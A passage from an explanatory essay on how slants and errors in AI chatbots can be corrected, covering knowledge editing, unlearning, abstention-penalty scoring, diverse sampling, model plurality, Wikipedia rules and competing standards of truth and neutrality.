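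State officials have similar powers, and one has already used them over a political slant. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta under the state's consumer protection law. Some chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last when asked to compare five recent presidents on antisemitism, and Bailey suggested that this might be deceptive. (The White House's order against "woke AI" from the same month covers only models that federal agencies buy.)

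Bailey's inquiry shows that an official can pursue a slant across several companies' products without a victim or a provable falsehood. It also shows the danger in that power, because a ranking of presidents on antisemitism cannot be checked against any record, and Bailey, who called the answers misleading, belonged to the same party as the president those answers criticised. He also sent a letter to Microsoft, although its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

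## How such distortions can be corrected

A court or regulator could order a provider to put the famine back into its chatbot's histories, but the provider would still need a way to do it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates stopping a harm from correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The block on Brian Hood's name, for example, stopped ChatGPT from repeating a false story about him but did not correct it. *Large AI Models Have a Prioritization Problem* (Jackson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that policymakers could change when models neglect important information: the training material, the training objectives, institutional safeguards and what people hear about AI. The easiest remedies deal with one fact at a time.

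### Changing one fact inside a model

Retraining a large model to correct one date would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to change the stored numbers directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated one layer of a network as a lookup table. The layer receives a list of numbers k that represents a subject, such as the land reform, and multiplies it by a grid of numbers W. The result, Wk, represents what the model recalls about the subject. To correct the fact, an engineer computes the result v that would make the model give the right answer, and then replaces W with

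W + (v − Wk)uᵀ.

Here u is a list chosen so that uᵀk = 1, which makes the new grid return exactly v for the land reform. Many lists have this property, and the method uses the one that disturbs other subjects least. The result for another subject k′ still shifts by uᵀk′ times the correction, so if uᵀk′ is 0.1, it shifts by a tenth of the correction. One edit does little damage this way, but the damage can add up over thousands of edits.

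An edit is quick and needs no retraining, but it doesn't automatically update related facts. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked edited models about facts that should have changed along with the edited one, and often got inconsistent answers. After an edit that moves the land reform from 1933 to 1931, a model might give the right year and still say that the reform came four years after the crash of 1929. In their tests, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the model.

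Unlearning aims to remove material from a model instead of replacing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested models after unlearning that was meant to remove certain texts while preserving the models' other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the material. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. Most of the material had evidently remained in the models after unlearning.

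Neither technique helps much with the famine, because a model that describes it accurately when asked already stores the fact and has no wrong entry to overwrite or delete.

### How a scanning error became a scientific term

Even a plain mistake can be hard to remove once it has spread. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two unrelated errors. In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in double columns, and digitisation later joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next. Decades after the papers were printed, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. This was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique,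 because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. To test whether language models had learned it, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. From what they knew about each model's training text, the researchers concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

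The test shows that the models had learned the phrase, but not how often they would use it unprompted, since the snippets came from papers that contained it. It also doesn't show how many of the 22 papers got the phrase from a chatbot. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the software engineer Alexander Magazinov, who flagged several of the papers, thinks that an AI model may have put the phrase into machine-written text, which a network of fraudulent authors then plagiarised. If so, a few machine-written passages could account for many papers.

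Publishers responded to the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in different ways. Springer Nature retracted one paper, though it also gave compromised peer review and irrelevant references as reasons. MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a paper about bacterial cellulose from date syrup, saying it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

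Removing the phrase from models is harder still. Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes, which few researchers outside large companies can search, and most providers don't disclose exactly what they train on. A provider could easily filter out every page that contains the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove the articles that explain the mistake. A model trained on the filtered text might never produce the phrase unprompted, but it also couldn't warn a student who had found it in one of the 22 papers. A better filter would delete the papers and keep the explanations, but someone would have to read the texts to tell them apart.

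Removing a distortion from one data collection also leaves copies of it elsewhere. Hopkins and colleagues describe how companies build products on each other's models and data, often with little documentation, and how one system's output becomes another's training data. A shop's AI assistant might still run on an older model years after the provider has corrected the newest one.

This case is about as easy to correct as such cases get, because the phrase is distinctive, nobody wants to keep it, and a search can find every copy. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles a week for known warning signs, now searches for it. The program can't search for nonsense that nobody has noticed yet. A search also wouldn't find pages that leave out a famine, because it would return only those that mention it.

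### Tests that charge for wrong answers

A change in scoring can act on a whole class of errors without anyone having to find them one by one. Because most tests give nothing for "I don't know", a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question, which they call an open rubric. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

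p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 75%, an error costs three points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The deduction can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. Kalai and colleagues took these figures from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, and their own later run gave both models somewhat lower accuracy. The table shows the scores per hundred questions.

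| Points lost per error | Answering pays above | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |

Even a small penalty for wrong answers puts the newer model ahead. The older model gets two more questions right but 49 more wrong, so any deduction above 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per error is enough. At one point per error, both models would score higher by answering nothing.

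These scores apply a penalty that the models didn't know about. With an open rubric, a model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and decline to answer when they are, so a cautious model no longer loses on accuracy. Stating the rule also affects whether a remedy raises a model's score. Having the models answer twice and decline when their answers disagreed lowered the ordinary accuracy of all four large models. When Kalai and colleagues stated a penalty of one point, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. With no penalty, they had the models choose the better of the two answers instead, and the scores still rose slightly. The experiment cost about $2,800, so expense is no great obstacle to changing a test.

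### Whether models follow the stated penalty

The proposal depends on models adjusting to the threshold stated in the question. The four large models mostly did, though not enough. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that small open models hardly adjust at all. Moon tested 12 versions of four models with three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 500 short factual questions. With a threshold of 75%, they declined to answer 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%.

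The extra line did not make the models follow the threshold. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, they should have declined more questions, but the share they declined fell by less than one percentage point. Without the line, it fell by 5.5 points. The models had learned from the wording that they could abstain, but not when they should. Even when Moon also told them how likely a given answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, the threshold made very little difference.

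Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to abstain correctly at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at other thresholds. The model answered 17% of the questions at a threshold of 30%, but 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%. At 75% it answered just 1%, but after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt, it answered over 90%.

Alternatively, a program can decide whether to give the model's answer. It prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct, uses questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and withholds the answer if that probability is too low. At a threshold of 50%, this let the models answer 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the "I abstain" line alone let them answer only 7%. At 75%, there was no clear advantage. When Moon worked out the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on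 another that included many obscure subjects, the program did worse at 75% than one that declined every question.

These results come from small models and are reported in one researcher's preprint, so they may not hold for the largest systems. They do show that frequent "I don't know" answers are weak evidence that a model has judged its own confidence well.

### Who has changed their scoring

Some testers now penalize wrong answers. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law and health. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which cites Kalai and colleagues, describes a score that deducts a point for each wrong answer. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

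The penalty still changes the order among today's best models. In the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and its other published figures imply that it got only about 59% right but less than 5% wrong. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time. VentureBeat reported rates of 88% and 85% for two Gemini 3 models in an earlier edition. The questions have changed since then, and nothing shows that the test caused the improvement, but a company can clearly build a model that declines to answer far more often than its predecessors did.

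The penalty counts for less in the ranking that gets the most attention. Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall intelligence index, which once gave accuracy and the hallucination rate 6.25% each. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy now counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest. Under the old weights, answering one more question would have lowered its expected index score unless it was certain to be right, but under the new ones, answering raises the expected score once the model is more than about 67% sure.

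Other adopters apply the penalty without announcing it. Kalai and colleagues mention the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which also subtracts one point per error. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer from a company's documents and subtracts four points per error, but doesn't tell the products. Under this penalty, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. Real customers rarely state a penalty either, so the tests show how the products behave in normal use, and Kalai and colleagues accept that such tests are more realistic. Stated penalties still seem to be rare in tests that influence purchases, and many of these tests give no credit for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none gave such credit.

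Even if every test penalized wrong answers, much of the problem would remain. A history that omits a famine contains no wrong answer, so it would lose no points, however large the penalty. Flattery would also go unpenalized unless the test included questions on which the user was wrong.

### Asking for several answers instead of one

Rare true claims need a different remedy. Zhang and colleagues, who explained how raters' liking for familiar text narrows answers, also proposed verbalised sampling, a simple way to widen them. Instead of requesting one reason why the western Roman Empire fell, a user or a product requests five, with the probability of each. The most typical single reason is invasions, but a request for probabilities typically produces a spread of reasons, which tends to resemble what the model learned in pretraining. A program can then pick one reason at random using the stated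 probabilities, or show the reader all of them.

In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from ordinary requests, and the gain was larger for more capable models. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy. The method needs no retraining and works on closed models, but generating five full answers takes several times as much computation as generating one. Few users will phrase requests this way themselves, so the product would need to do it for them.

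Providers could also change the training itself. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt and scored them. They rewarded the least common of the high-scoring answers and penalised the most common of the low-scoring ones. The model's stories were about 75% more varied than after standard training, and its invented characters about 46% more varied, at similar quality.

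This counteracts the bias towards familiar text. If invasions, economic decline and epidemics all score well as causes of Rome's fall, training favours epidemics, the least common of the three. But an invented cause would be rarer still, and if the scoring didn't mark it down, training would favour it instead. The method is therefore safer for stories than for history, unless someone who knows the subject does the scoring.

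Neither method adds anything that the model hasn't learned. In the famine example, they could at best raise the share of histories that mention the famine from 5% to 10%, by undoing the loss from preference training. Retrieval can bring in claims from outside the model, but only if somebody has published them in the sources being searched.

### Many models in place of one

If every model leans the same way, readers might learn more from a group of models that lean in different ways. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether such a group also degrades less when models learn from each other's output. They trained one small model on a fixed collection of Wikipedia text, or divided the same text at random among 2, 4 or 16 copies of that model. Each trained model then generated new text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled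 the group's output, redistributed it as training text for the next round, and repeated this for ten rounds.

They judged the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average −log p penalty on real text that the models hadn't trained on. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next piece of text was as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely pieces, so a lower perplexity is better.

At first the single model did best, because it had the most real text to learn from, but its predictions then got worse quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best in both model families that Hodel and West tried. With models nearly three times as large, a group of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in every round helped the single model most, but a group still did better in the long run.

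Hodel and West give two explanations for this. A model gains little from text it wrote itself, while text from a model with different training can still contain something new to it. Dividing the text also gives each model less of it, which helps once most of the text is bad. This second effect is unrelated to diversity and complicates the result, although further checks suggested that it couldn't explain the whole difference.

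The experiment used models thousands of times smaller than today's chatbots. It also measured how well they predict text, not whether they mention more facts. And the groups were different by design. Competing companies train on much the same web pages, so a market with ten chatbots may contain far fewer than ten independent views. Unequal popularity reduces the number further. If one of four models has 70% of the users and the others 10% each, the Hill-Shannon formula gives

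D = exp(−0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 2.6,

and that assumes that the four have nothing in common.

One really different model can help readers more than many similar ones. Suppose four people each ask a different chatbot about the country, and each chatbot mentions the famine 5% of the time. There is about a 19% chance that at least one of them reads about it. If one of the four chatbots was trained on the work of the country's own historians and mentions the famine 60% of the time, the chance rises to about 66%. The four people still have to talk to each other, because the three who asked an ordinary chatbot will see no reason to ask another.

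Hodel and West suggest that governments should first require more openness about training, then monitor how similar models are to one another, and finally subsidise models that use less common text or serve minority communities. They compare the subsidies to the tax exemption for American credit unions, which helps keep different kinds of lender in business. The main drawback is that a specialised model may be worse at everything else. The more diverse groups in the experiment also performed worse at the start, and a company that has to win customers this year may not wait for later benefits.

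### Repairing the record that models learn from

Different models can disagree usefully only if they have different sources. Wikipedia matters more than most sources because people read it directly and nearly every provider trains on it. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimated that a little over 5% of new English articles in August 2024 contained a lot of AI-generated text. The detectors had a 1% false-alarm rate, so the true share is somewhat uncertain.

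In August 2025, the editors of English Wikipedia agreed that administrators could delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs of being chatbot output that nobody had checked. The signs include sentences addressed to the person who typed the prompt and references to books that don't exist. In 2026, the editors barred people from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copy-editing and translation.

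These rules keep out invented references and protect later models from some of the copying that causes model collapse. But they take up volunteers' time, and they work best against careless users. An editor who repeats a chatbot's omission in her own words breaks no rule. A strict ban may also discourage people with poor English who know something about the famine that the existing editors don't.

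Scientific journals correct their record by retracting papers, but a retraction is useful only if readers learn of it. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant problem. The researchers also asked the model whether claims from the retracted papers were true, and its answers leaned towards yes about two-thirds of the time.

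Some of those claims may be true, since journals also retract papers for faked peer review or copied text. The model is small and out of date, but the cause of the failure is likely to last. A paper may be copied and discussed on hundreds of pages before the journal retracts it, while the retraction notice is usually one short page. A model that learns best what appears most often in its training data will therefore learn the claim better than the correction.

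A chatbot could easily look up a paper's registration number in Retraction Watch's database of retracted papers before citing it. Crossref, the organisation that registers most journal articles, bought the database in 2023 and opened it to everyone. This check would catch papers that a journal has retracted, but it would have caught only one of the 22 papers with "vegetative electron microscopy".

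Money can fund new writing as well as corrections to existing text. Since 2025, the internet company Cloudflare has let websites charge AI crawlers for each visit. In January 2026, the foundation behind Wikipedia announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others were paying for fast, reliable access to its articles. Such payments make it easier to keep producing work that chatbots would otherwise use for free.

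Paying publishers for each use doesn't by itself correct a slant, because the publishers whose articles a provider already uses most will earn most. To shift the balance, someone has to pay for the missing material. In the famine example, the collection holds 1,000 accounts of the country, of which 200 mention the famine. Reaching the historians' share of 60% would take 1,000 new accounts that mention it, since (200 + 1,000)/(1,000 + 1,000) = 0.6. If finding, scanning and checking each memoir cost $100, the total would be $100,000, which is little for a large provider but a great deal for an archive in a poor country. There may be hundreds of such gaps.

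An engineer could get the same share for almost nothing by counting each of the 200 existing accounts six times in training, since 1,200 of the resulting 2,000 accounts would mention the famine. That would mean deciding that the collection gives the famine too little weight, which the government that denies the famine would call bias.

### Truth, balance or a range of views

Any remedy that goes beyond correcting plain errors needs a standard to aim for, and people disagree about what that standard should be. Truth is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't determine which six of twenty true events belong in a short history. It does settle the date of the land reform and whether "vegetative electron microscopy" is a real term, and it rules out denying the famine.

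Balance, or equal treatment of opposing sides, works better for questions of value, such as whether to raise taxes. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same help from opposite political positions, for example essays for and against a policy. A model passes if both responses are equally careful. This is a sensible check on a writing assistant, but it can do harm when applied to facts. An answer that treats the record of a massacre and its denial as equally good is balanced, but Ortu and colleagues rightly counted such answers as failures.

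Presenting a range of views avoids reducing every question to two sides. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways to do this. A model could present all the reasonable answers to a question, or it could give each answer as often as some population would. For Rome, the first approach means naming invasions, economic decline and epidemics together. The second would mean mentioning the famine in 60% of short histories if the population is historians, but perhaps in 5% if it is the general public abroad. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable in the first approach, and which population to match in the second.

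In July 2025, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

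The order's supporters can point to Google's Gemini, whose image generator drew Vikings and America's founders as people of various races in February 2024. Google had tuned it to show a range of people and hadn't excluded requests where that made no sense. Google apologised and paused the feature. Its attempt to correct one slant had falsified history, and a rule that puts accuracy first would have prevented this. The order also leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone except the federal government.

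Critics reply that the order itself isn't neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among that ideology's concepts, though researchers study both empirically and disagree about the results. The order names no comparable ideology on the right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued in *President Trump's War on "Woke AI" Is a Civil Liberties Nightmare* (2025) that the government was using its purchasing power to push companies to drop efforts to reduce bias, and that this would make models less accurate. Providers often sell much the same model to the government and the public, so the pressure could also affect the models the public uses.

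Both sides have a point, since the order's first principle is hard to object to but its list of forbidden ideas is hard to reconcile with its second principle. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, because choices about data, training and wording all favour some views over others, but that developers can still bring models closer to neutrality.

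The word "intentionally" in the neutrality principle causes a further problem for structural distortions. A provider that trains on whatever text is plentiful, and so leaves the famine out of 95% of its histories, has not intentionally built in a judgment, whereas a provider that counts the famine accounts six times to correct this has done so. Read literally, the principle therefore restricts the correction more than the distortion, although the requirement of historical accuracy favors the correction.

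The order does let companies meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their hidden instructions, specifications and test results. A provider could state publicly that it wants about 60% of its short histories to mention the famine, because that is how often historians mention it. Anyone who thought the figure wrong, including the government that denies the famine, would then have to challenge the historians' practice.
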